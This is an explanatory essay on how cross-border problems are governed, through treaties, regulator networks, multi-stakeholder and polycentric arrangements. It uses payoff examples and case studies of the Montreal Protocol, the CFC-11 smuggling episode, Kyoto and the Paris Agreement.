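# Treaties, Networks and Multi-Stakeholder Bodies: How Problems That Cross Borders Are Governed, and What This Suggests for Advanced Technologies

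## Ways to govern problems that cross borders

Some problems are beyond any one government because their causes or effects cross borders. A country can stop its own factories from releasing gases that thin the ozone layer and still lose its protection from the sun if factories elsewhere keep releasing them. A bank that fails in one country can bring down lenders in several others. There is no world government to impose a remedy, so states, companies and other organisations have to work one out among themselves. Political scientists call this global governance, and over the past century it has settled into a few recognisable forms.

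### Treaties, networks and mixed bodies

The most familiar form is the treaty regime, a binding agreement between states together with the meetings, secretariat and procedures that run it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, and they still meet every year to review progress. Such agreements are binding only in a limited sense. A treaty does not bind states that never join, and most treaties allow members to leave. Any enforcement has to come from the members themselves, because there is no international police force to provide it.

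In a regulators' network, national agencies agree common standards directly with each other, without a treaty, and each applies them at home under its own law. The international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter (1997), in *The Real New World Order*, argued that the state was splitting into courts, agencies and ministries that deal with their foreign counterparts without going through diplomats, rather than disappearing as many people then believed. The agencies prefer to use memoranda of understanding, which they initial themselves and which don't need the signature of the head of government or the legislature. Her leading example is the Basel Committee, a group of twelve central bank governors who in 1988 agreed on how much capital the banks under their supervision must hold. The committee decides by consensus, and its decisions have no formal legal force.

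Slaughter argues that such agreements enforce themselves, since each regulator finds it easier to apply its own law when the others do likewise. This is persuasive for securities fraud, where a border is the fraudster's best protection from regulators. It is less persuasive for a rule that costs a country's own banks business while foreign banks ignore it. In her later book, *A New World Order* (2004), Slaughter says networks are good at extending regulators' reach, building trust and reputations, passing on good practice and training officials from poorer countries. She accepts that they have no central authority that can force compliance, and she expects them to work alongside, and often inside, older international organisations.

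Slaughter wanted government officials in these networks because voters can hold officials to account, at least in a democracy. In looser groupings of public and private actors, it is often unclear who is exercising power for whom. Multi-stakeholder bodies deliberately accept that risk. In these organisations, companies, technical experts and civil society take part in decisions, with or without governments. The usual example is ICANN, the corporation that administers the internet's domain names.

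In *Multistakeholderism*, Raymond and DeNardis (2015) define the term as at least two of four classes of actor (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society) working together on something they regard as a public matter, under procedural rules that spread authority among them. The four classes allow eleven combinations, and the balance of authority can differ within each one, so two bodies with the same label may have little in common. Raymond and DeNardis also found that internet governance, where the label is most popular, often does not meet this definition. It is therefore useful to check which participants in such a body can vote and which can only give their views.

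One can join a treaty regime, a regulators' network or a multi-stakeholder body. The two remaining terms describe relationships among such bodies. In polycentric governance, many decision centres are formally independent but take one another into account, and no single centre is in charge. The original example is a large American city region, with its separate municipalities, counties and special districts. A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern the same subject, with no hierarchy among them. One example is the set of treaties and organisations that decide who owns plant genes.

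These categories overlap a good deal. A treaty can be part of a polycentric system. For example, the United Nations climate convention operates alongside development-bank funds, regional carbon markets and city pledges, many of which it does not control. Raymond and DeNardis point out that a diplomatic arrangement between states alone can count as polycentric without being multi-stakeholder, but they find it hard to imagine a multi-stakeholder arrangement that is not polycentric. It is therefore usually more useful to ask what a treaty adds to the other centres of decision, and what they can do without it, than to ask whether to choose a treaty or polycentric governance.

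### Overlapping rules and forum shopping

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term "regime complex". For most of history, people treated seeds and plant extracts as a common heritage, free to all. During the twentieth century, as plant breeding and then biotechnology made genes valuable, governments turned wild plants into national property and gave breeders and drug companies rights over what they made from them. No single negotiation brought this about. Raustiala and Victor count five clusters of international rules: the treaties on plant breeders' rights that began in 1961, the accords negotiated at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, an international network of crop research centres with its gene banks, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Each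 has its own purpose and participants. When two conflict, no agreed rule settles which prevails.

Rules already in force elsewhere constrain what negotiators can write. Negotiators also cannot make every detail consistent across five forums, so they use broad wording, or "savings clauses" that mark where one agreement stops and another begins, and leave officials to resolve the contradictions when they implement the agreements.

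Having several forums also encourages forum shopping, in which a party picks whichever of the overlapping institutions has the rules that suit it best. In the plant case, developing countries wanted state-controlled mechanisms that would make companies share their profits with the countries where the plants grew, while industrialised countries preferred to leave more to the market. The biodiversity convention promotes such sharing and the trade agreement sets minimum standards for protecting intellectual property, so a government with firm views on the matter has reason to prefer one forum to the other. How far it can act on that preference depends on who may join each forum and how closely their issues are connected.

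*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) argues that a regime complex can be more than a treaty that failed to come together. It places regime complexes between a single comprehensive, hierarchical institution and scattered, unconnected ones. A comprehensive regime emerges when nearly all the most powerful actors want similar things across a broad subject. World trade rules came close to this for decades, because the private gains were large and members extended them to one another. Climate change, by contrast, combines many problems (cutting emissions, paying poorer countries, supplying credible science, adapting to damage), each with its own winners and losers. States that moved early also built institutions that suited them, and they are reluctant to rebuild them.

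Under those conditions, Keohane and Victor think, a loose set of institutions, or "regime complex", adapts more easily than any comprehensive treaty that governments could agree on. They do not claim that a regime complex is better than an ideal treaty, and they hold that it must still meet tests such as coherence, effectiveness and accountability. In the published version of the article, Keohane and Victor (2011) are blunter about results. They see little reason to expect emission cuts fast enough to stop warming at two degrees, so even the best available arrangement may fail to solve the problem.

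### From city government to the climate

The idea of polycentric governance is older and comes from the study of American local government rather than diplomacy. In the 1950s, scholars in that field objected to having dozens of cities, counties and special districts run a single urban area. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) examined that complaint in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. Critics described a "crazy-quilt pattern" and "organized chaos", and wanted to merge the pieces into larger units, ideally under one dominant centre, which Ostrom and colleagues noted was sometimes called "Gargantua".

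They began their alternative by defining "polycentric" as having many centres of decision that are formally independent of each other. Independence alone does not make these centres a system. They may work as one if they take each other into account when they compete, sign contracts and cooperate with one another, or turn to some central mechanism to settle disputes, but whether they do has to be established by observation. *Polycentricity in Global Governance* (McGinnis, 2016) makes the same point with a three-step scale. Many authorities with overlapping domains are only a fragmented system. They become "proto-polycentric" when they start adjusting to one another, and fully polycentric when some overall order results. McGinnis, who spent decades working on the concept, also calls it almost impossible to define precisely.

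Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and collaborator, reviewed the evidence on whether the crazy quilt worked in an article on climate policy, *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010). Researchers studying Californian water supply in the 1960s found that public and private agencies organised themselves productively at several scales without a clear hierarchy. Her own group then compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods, and never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in the same metropolitan area at direct services to citizens. In a further study of 80 metropolitan areas, the group found that departments rarely duplicated each other's services to the same people.

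This is decent evidence against the view that many authorities must mean chaos. It is less clear how far it applies to relations between countries. American cities and counties sit under state legislatures and courts that can settle their disputes, and Vincent Ostrom's later definition, which McGinnis quotes, describes independent units adjusting to one another "within a general system of rules". That general system is weak between countries. Elinor Ostrom's use of the analogy is more modest than some of her admirers' and holds up fairly well against this objection. She says that large units were part of what made city regions work, but that small and medium ones were necessary too, and that it is therefore a mistake to assume that only the global scale matters for global problems.

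In her 2010 article, Ostrom argues against what she calls the conventional theory of collective action, which predicts that nobody will make a sacrifice for a shared benefit unless an outside authority makes the rules, monitors compliance and punishes violations. For the climate, that would mean waiting for an enforceable world treaty. Ostrom finds that the prediction fails in a surprisingly large number of small and medium-sized groups, such as communities that share a natural resource, and she offers several mechanisms to explain why.

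Cooperation depends mainly on trust. People will make sacrifices now if they see a long-term benefit and believe that most others are doing their part. That belief grows where people can earn a reputation for keeping their word and return each other's cooperation, which is easier in modest-sized units than in a world assembly. Participants also monitor one another, which keeps their trust well founded. Larger units remain useful when someone refuses to contribute or a local tyrant takes over.

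Many centres can also try different approaches. Oberlin College in Ohio gave students in its dormitories feedback on their electricity use, along with education and incentives, and consumption fell by 32 percent. Other institutions can copy what worked and avoid what did not. Finally, many actions that help the world also help whoever takes them. Insulation cuts a household's heating bill as well as its emissions, and a city that reduces traffic gets cleaner air. To that extent, they are not making a sacrifice for others, and the conventional theory does not apply.

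Ostrom gives the objections a full section. Emissions can leak when a factory moves from a strict jurisdiction to a lax one. Inconsistent policies split the market for new technology. Certifiers of carbon projects may be unqualified or overworked. Some firms game the rules. Under one carbon-credit scheme, refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much from destroying a waste gas as from selling the refrigerant, and some appear to have produced the gas to earn the credits. Ostrom also calls free riding a major problem. She concedes that polycentric systems "are not a panacea" and that the efforts under way in 2010 had not yet greatly reduced the world's emissions.

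Ostrom also did not think that they make a treaty unnecessary. She describes an international agreement as a vital but missing step, and in a companion article, *Nested externalities and polycentric institutions* (2010), she calls a global regime "a necessity" and presents polycentric action as a way to start cutting emissions and to spur international regimes into doing their part. Citing her against treaties leaves out this part of her argument. Her case for polycentric action is weakest on scale. Her best evidence comes from groups whose members can observe each other, and it is an open question whether the trust found in such groups can form among nearly two hundred governments. Later studies of polycentric systems are more useful on this question.

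### Three kinds of problem

The form of governance that suits a problem depends largely on what each participant gains by doing its part, as a simple numerical example shows.

Suppose ten countries share a polluted sea. Each can spend 10 on cleaning it, which gives every one of the ten, including itself, a benefit worth 3. If all ten pay, each spends 10 and receives 30, leaving it 20 better off than if nobody had paid. But each country's own payment costs it 10 and brings it only 3, so it loses 7 by paying, whatever the others do.

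| Other countries that pay | Result if this country pays | Result if it abstains | Result if it abstains and bears a penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 | −8 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 | 19 |

Without a penalty, abstaining is better by 7 in every row, so each country abstains and all ten end with nothing when they could have had 20. This is free riding, which means enjoying the benefit of others' efforts without contributing. Game theorists call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999), an economist who studies treaties, observes that a system without central authority may be unable to sustain the efficient outcome in such a game. The sea is also an aggregate-effort problem, one whose outcome depends on everyone's combined effort. Greenhouse gas emissions are the standard example.

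One solution is to penalize countries that abstain, as the last column shows. With a penalty of 8, a country has a net loss of 7 if it pays and a loss of 8 if it stays out, so it pays. The penalty can be a fine or the loss of a benefit reserved for members. An arrangement that limits membership and reserves benefits in this way is called a club. Keohane and Victor cite the international convention on pollution from ships, where compliance rose sharply once major ports could turn away ships that broke the rules.

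Among states, however, the other members have to impose the penalty. Suppose the penalty of 8 is the combined effect of trade restrictions by all nine other countries, each adding about 0.9. With seven members, an outsider loses only about 6.2, which is less than the 7 it would lose by joining, so it stays out. With eight members, it loses about 7.1, so it joins. There are now two stable outcomes, everyone in or everyone out, and the difficulty is moving from the second to the first. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, reach the same conclusion in a more general model, finding that linking trade to a shared good at best turns the free-riding problem into a coordination game. That is a large improvement, but it does not guarantee success. The threat also has to be credible, even though trade restrictions hurt those who impose them,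 and it requires verification, meaning that others can check whether a party has done what it promised.

The same ten countries illustrate the other solutions that Keohane and Victor describe. If each country also gains 8 in local benefits, such as better fishing off its own beaches, paying 10 brings it 11, and it will clean up without a treaty. This is Ostrom's point about local benefits. If a new technology cuts the cost from 10 to 2, a country's own share of 3 is reason enough to act. Pioneers may also profit by selling the equipment.

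Alternatively, four countries could agree that all will stop if any one stops. Each receives 12, spends 10 and keeps 2. A member that cheated would end up with nothing, so the pact holds as long as the members can monitor one another. A small treaty on North Pacific fur seals worked on roughly this principle. However, the four members gain only 2 each while the six outsiders gain 12 each, for a total of 80, compared with 200 under full cooperation. Small groups can keep promises more easily than large ones, but on an aggregate-effort problem they may leave most of the work undone.

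In a weakest-link problem, one actor's failure can harm everyone. When ten laboratories hold a dangerous virus and a leak from any of them could start an epidemic, extra care at nine does not make up for carelessness at the tenth. If each laboratory follows the safety rules with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With twenty laboratories, it falls to about 36 percent.

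Average compliance is misleading in such cases. If nine of the laboratories rise to 0.99 and the tenth falls to 0.60, the average hardly changes, but the chance that all comply drops to about 55 percent. Money and attention should therefore go to the worst performer, which may be poor, badly run or unwilling to admit inspectors. An agreement does little good if only the careful join. Penalties may not help either if the weakest member is willing to comply but lacks the means. In that case, training and equipment, which Slaughter says regulators' networks provide, matter more than threats.

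A coordination problem is the easiest of the three to govern. Everyone gains by following the same rule, so the rule is largely self-enforcing. If each of ten countries gains 5 from using a common format for sending data, and a country that adopts its own format gains nothing because its machines can no longer exchange data with the rest, then no country gains by leaving. Inspectors and penalties would be unnecessary, and a voluntary body of engineers may do as well as a treaty.

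Trouble arises earlier, over which standard to adopt, because each company would like the world to use the one it already makes. It can also arise later, because no country will switch to a better format alone, even if switching together would give everyone 6. The old format may then stay in use long after a better one appears. In *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett (2016) contrasts coordination with free riding and concludes that the international system is "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination", so negotiators should look for parts of a problem that they can recast as coordination.

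In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett adds two types to this list: goods that a single state or a few can supply for everyone, and mutual restraint, where states must agree on what not to do. Keohane and Victor give an example of the need for restraint. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it may be so easy that one country could do it alone, so the task is to make action harder. Real problems also mix the types. Laboratory safety is a weakest-link problem for the world, but each laboratory is also tempted to free ride because precautions cost money.

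### The prediction

If this reasoning is right, the form of governance must fit the kind of problem. Voluntary networks and expert bodies should work well for coordination but badly where members gain by defecting. Progress on aggregate-effort problems should come only when something changes the payoff, whether a penalty, a members-only benefit, a cheaper technology or a local gain. A treaty that only records good intentions should change little. Weakest-link problems should require near-universal membership, verification, and help for those least able to comply.

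Ozone, climate, nuclear technology, the internet, finance and biotechnology are all cases that can test this claim. It would count against the claim if a voluntary network persuaded reluctant members to make large sacrifices without penalties or private gain, or if a small club solved a weakest-link problem while dangerous actors remained outside it.

Testing this idea can lead to circular reasoning. Because penalties and inventions can turn one kind of problem into another, anyone can always look at a success and claim that the problem must have been an easy one of coordination all along. To avoid this, researchers have to ask first what each government or company stood to gain or lose before the institution existed, and only then what the institution changed.

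## The ozone treaty and its trade rules

The Montreal Protocol is the strongest evidence that a treaty can deal with a global problem. Every country has joined it, and the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs it, reports that members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Some of that might have happened without the treaty, so this section begins with what governments and companies wanted before it existed.

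### Before the treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were hard to give up because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone loss lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

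A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, which makes ozone depletion an aggregate-effort problem. Yet the United States had good reason to act alone because, unlike the ten countries around the polluted sea, it stood to gain far more from its own effort than it spent. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's cuts would cost Americans about $21 billion. It valued the benefits to them, mostly skin cancer deaths avoided, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part, and at about $3.6 trillion if others did.

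Few governments had to agree. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) lists 1986 consumption of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used to put out fires) for twenty large users, counting the European Community as one. The Community, the United States, Japan and Russia accounted for about 85 percent of the total.

Few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, went from opposing controls to supporting them. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that DuPont did not already have substitutes to sell, contrary to a common account. The company had stopped looking for new substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, once international talks were under way. That October it announced that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years, given suitable incentives.

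Companies needed regulation to give them an incentive to develop substitutes for CFCs. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so they would sell only if customers had no choice. American firms also expected their own government to restrict CFCs, and they preferred rules that bound their foreign competitors as well. Substitutes were in sight by 1987 partly because companies expected a treaty.

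### The deal in Montreal

Governments signed a framework agreement in Vienna in March 1985 that committed them to research and cooperation but limited no chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze three halons at 1986 levels. They controlled both production and consumption so that no region would gain a commercial advantage.

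The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven parties, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. A threshold like this protects early joiners, who have no obligations until enough others have ratified, and makes it harder for a large user to wait while others start. American industry used about a third of the world's CFCs, so the treaty could hardly begin without the United States. It took effect in January 1989.

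Article 4 restricts trade with countries outside the treaty (non-parties). Members had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990, and all members had to stop exporting to them from 1993. Also from 1993, any exports to non-parties counted toward a member's own consumption, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. Another ban covered goods that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers.

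Negotiators also left open the possibility of a much wider ban, covering goods made with CFCs but not containing them. It would have affected most of the world's electronics. In 1993 the treaty's experts advised against it because CFC solvents leave no detectable trace on a circuit board, and the members dropped the idea.

A non-party could escape all of these bans by meeting the treaty's limits and submitting data to prove it. The bans therefore penalized countries that refused to meet the limits, and a country with some other objection to signing could avoid them.

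### What the ban did to an outsider's choice

Without Article 4, staying out of the treaty would have been attractive. As members cut production, a country outside the treaty could have kept using cheap refrigerants, won customers from firms that had to use more expensive ones, and attracted factories that wanted to move. It would still have benefited from a thicker ozone layer. Article 4's trade ban removed most of these advantages.

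South Korea is the best example of how the trade rules pressed countries to join. Its output of the chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching were well above any aid it could expect. But Korea also exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the trade rules threatened its access to American and European buyers. It joined in 1992. The members did not abandon the idea of an electronics ban until the following year, so the possibility of a ban may have been enough to bring Korea in without any government having to enforce one.

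As in the ten-country example, the pressure on outsiders grew as more countries joined. Members could also carry out the threat of trade bans without much harm to themselves, because they were giving up CFCs anyway and the bans protected their firms from being undercut.

The threat was much weaker for a country that could make its own CFCs and sell them at home. DeSombre points out that producers such as China and India could have formed a trading bloc outside the treaty, which would have given smaller countries somewhere else to buy CFCs. Forecasters expected those two countries to account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. The treaty also gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but before the members met in London in 1990, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world to have joined.

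At that meeting the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million, with another $80 million to cover China and India if they joined. China joined soon afterwards and India followed in 1992. Developing and industrialised countries each hold seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee, and a vote passes only with a majority of each group. The United States had at first opposed the fund, fearing that poorer countries would expect the same in later environmental treaties. Poorer countries did expect it, and later treaties on biodiversity and climate included similar promises.

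The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the Fund's money from the effect of the trade rules. It suggests that China and India plausibly joined because of the Fund, after which almost every other country had little reason to stay out.

Paying countries to phase out ozone-depleting substances also gave them a reason to expand first. India's consumption nearly tripled between 1986 and 1994, and China's nearly doubled, as the rules allowed. In 1996 China asked the Fund to pay for converting one halon plant while it was building others. The Fund's committee refused to pay for conversions in such cases and ruled out aid for any plant built after August 1995.

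### Changing the terms without a new treaty

The cuts agreed in 1987 were far too small. The OECD cites a study by Dutch and American institutes that projected skin cancer cases under different levels of control. The researchers expected cases to quadruple by 2100 with no controls and to double under the original protocol. Under the terms that members had agreed by 1992, they expected the increase to peak at about 10 percent around 2060.

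Members could move this quickly because an unusual clause lets them speed up the timetable for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment can pass with the votes of two-thirds of the parties, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, and it binds all parties six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. In practice, the parties have decided adjustments by consensus. Adjustments turned the 50 percent cut in the main CFCs into a complete phase-out by 1996 in industrialised countries.

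Governments are unlikely to accept such a rule unless they trust the advice behind it. Expert panels report to them on the science, the effects of ozone loss, and the cost and availability of alternatives. The technical panels include people from industry, which creates a risk of bias but has also spread knowledge. Oil and gas representatives who had served on the halon panels later changed how their own companies fought fires, and eventually how the industry did.

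The treaty secures compliance mostly by helping countries that fall behind. Any member, or the secretariat, can raise doubts about a country's performance with a committee of ten parties, and a country can report itself. The committee looks for a friendly solution and makes recommendations to the full meeting, which can arrange aid, issue a caution or, arguably, suspend a member. The drafters avoided anything like a trial because they feared it would make governments defensive. Their approach suited the first cases, which involved Russia, Latvia and Lithuania, whose economies had collapsed along with the Soviet Union. All three reported themselves, and the members recommended international funding to help them comply.

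Smugglers, who were harder to control, moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the 1990s, often disguising new gas as recycled. DeSombre traces the demand largely to American car owners, who faced a steep tax on CFCs or paying $200 to $800 to convert an old air conditioner. She expected the trade to fade as the cars wore out, and thought the tax had done more good than the smuggling had done harm. The treaty's members responded to the smuggling by requiring licences for imports and exports.

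### Good design or an easy problem?

Barrett attributes the treaty's success to its design. In his view, the trade ban turned a free-riding problem into a coordination problem, the threshold helped countries join together, and the Fund compensated those that would otherwise have lost by joining.

DeSombre also admires the design, especially the adjustments, but she warns against copying it carelessly. The chemicals were few, man-made and mostly confined to industry. The countries most worried about the ozone layer were also doing most of the damage, so they could largely fix it by regulating their own companies, and those companies could profit from the replacements. Carbon dioxide comes from a far wider range of activities, which makes it much harder to regulate.

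The favourable conditions and the treaty's design partly explain different things. The conditions, rather than Article 4, explain why the United States and DuPont wanted a treaty. They do not explain why Korea joined despite having a growing industry to protect, or why China and India joined after saying openly that they would do so only if someone paid. The design deserves much of the credit for bringing these countries in. It is less clear that the same design would work for a problem in which the leading countries expected to lose, because someone has to want the treaty enough to threaten outsiders and pay reluctant countries, as the largest user did in this case.

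### The CFC-11 episode

Once every country had joined, there were no outsiders left to penalise. The remaining risk was that a member country or companies inside it would break the rules, and the treaty relies on governments to report their own production.

By 2010 developing countries were also supposed to have stopped making CFCs, and governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to blow insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air, which had been falling steadily, fell only about half as fast after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, and inferred that someone was making the gas again.

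The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found foam makers in China who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby traced much of the gas using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which sample air blowing in from the mainland. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to trace the rest.

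The Chinese government stepped up inspections and shut down illegal production. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level, and global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes lower than in 2018.

The unexpected CFC-11 production probably did little lasting damage because it ended quickly. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, a 2019 modelling paper, estimated that ten years of such production for foam would delay the end of the ozone hole by a few years, since foam keeps leaking CFC-11 long after a factory closes. Continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year from all sources would have delayed recovery by well over a decade.

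Verification succeeded in this case because scientists happened to have instruments downwind. The treaty's own reporting system did not catch the violation. In *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) described unexpected emissions of several other controlled gases and called on governments to close the gaps.

Progress since then has been slow. In November 2026 the parties again discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is more abundant in the air than countries' reported emissions would produce. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged members to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that lack them, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on terms for the host countries.

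The existing monitoring network is shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency that coordinates much of this monitoring, that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. This looks like a poor way to save money, because without the stations in Korea and Japan, the world would have known that someone was cheating but not where.

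### Recovery, feedstocks and the Kigali Amendment

The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman, quoted in NOAA (2026), estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000.

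Levels of ozone-depleting substances are the better measure. In the Antarctic stratosphere, they have fallen since about 2000 by roughly a third of the amount needed to return to their level before the ozone hole appeared, as Montzka explains in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep to current policies. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

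An old exemption may push those dates back. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, which are raw materials for making other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators assumed only 0.5 percent of this material would escape and that production would decline. Emissions have turned out to be much higher. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade. Members could close this gap without inventing anything new, but they would be regulating a growing business, whereas the largest producer of CFCs had decided to leave that business.

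Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), used to replace CFCs, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to phase them down through the same treaty, this time to protect the climate. The 2022 assessment estimated that this would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. A ban on trading HFCs with countries that stay out begins only in 2033, so most governments joined well before it could restrict their trade.

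Early results are good. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

Funding is the treaty's weak point. Its technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica. The parties settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. That is little more than half of the panel's lowest figure, though the secretariat calls it adequate. Many developing countries joined the original treaty on the understanding that others would pay, and they have used this as leverage before. During funding talks in 1999, Malaysia said it would have to delay its CFC phase-out until more money was available.

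## Climate agreements and networks of cities and firms

Governments first tried to handle climate change the way they had handled ozone depletion. In 1992 they signed a general agreement, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set no targets, and five years later they added a protocol with binding emissions cuts. But coal and oil had no cheap substitute in the 1990s, and most countries stood to lose by cutting emissions on their own. When the binding approach stalled, governments turned to voluntary pledges, and thousands of cities and companies made pledges too. Climate policy became the main testing ground for Ostrom's polycentric theory.

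### Why Kyoto's binding targets failed

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to cut their emissions to an average of 5 percent below 1990 levels, and let them trade emission allowances with one another. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *UN Climate Talks*, notes that China and India, already large emitters, had no obligation to cut. This was arguably fair, since rich countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to fix it. But the exemption covered the countries where emissions were growing fastest, and it gave American opponents their best argument. Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound only developed countries. President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify the protocol, and in March 2001 the Bush administration withdrew, saying that Kyoto was not in the country's economic interest.

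Like the ozone treaty, Kyoto had an entry threshold, but a less useful one. The protocol could take effect once its members included industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36 percent, so the others could reach the threshold without it only if Russia joined. Russia's target was to keep its emissions at their 1990 level. They had already fallen far below that level when the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia didn't need to make any cuts and had allowances to sell. It ratified in 2004, and Kyoto took effect the following February without the United States, the world's largest emitter.

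The Kyoto Protocol included a penalty. A country that missed its target for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. But the next period's targets were still to be negotiated, and a government could refuse a new target or leave the protocol. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later without incurring the penalty. Japan and Russia remained members but took no targets for the second period. The amendment containing those targets took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

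Kyoto failed because the governments for which a target would have been expensive either never had one or could leave without penalty. The protocol had no equivalent of the ozone treaty's trade ban to penalize countries that stayed out. Such a ban would have been far more expensive to impose, because almost every manufactured product takes fossil energy to make. Cheating was not the main problem, since all 36 countries that remained bound by first-period targets met them, although nine had to buy credits to do so, and the Soviet collapse and the 2008 recession accounted for much of the emissions cuts in others.

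### How the Paris Agreement works

After governments failed to agree on a successor to Kyoto at Copenhagen in 2009, they adopted a different design in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each government writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. It must submit a new one every five years, and each is expected to be stronger than the last. Most governments must also report on their emissions and progress every two years, and outside experts review the reports. Every five years, before preparing their next pledges, the members assess their collective progress in a global stocktake.

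The Paris Agreement legally requires governments to submit pledges and reports, but not to achieve what they pledge. A committee reviews lapses but cannot punish them. Negotiators kept the targets non-binding partly so that President Obama could bring the United States into the agreement without a Senate vote.

The Paris Agreement therefore relies on reputation, reciprocity and mutual monitoring, the mechanisms Ostrom found in small groups. In the example of the polluted sea, though, the embarrassment of doing nothing would have to reduce a country's payoff by more than 7 to change its decision.

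The pledges due in 2025 were the first to follow a global stocktake, so they are a reasonable test. By that November, only 60 parties, with 63 percent of the world's emissions, had submitted pledges for 2035, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming*. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges each year with what the climate goals require. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* found that projected warming this century, if countries met their pledges in full, had fallen from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. But a change of method produced 0.1°C of that improvement, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. It concluded that the new pledges had barely lowered projected warming.

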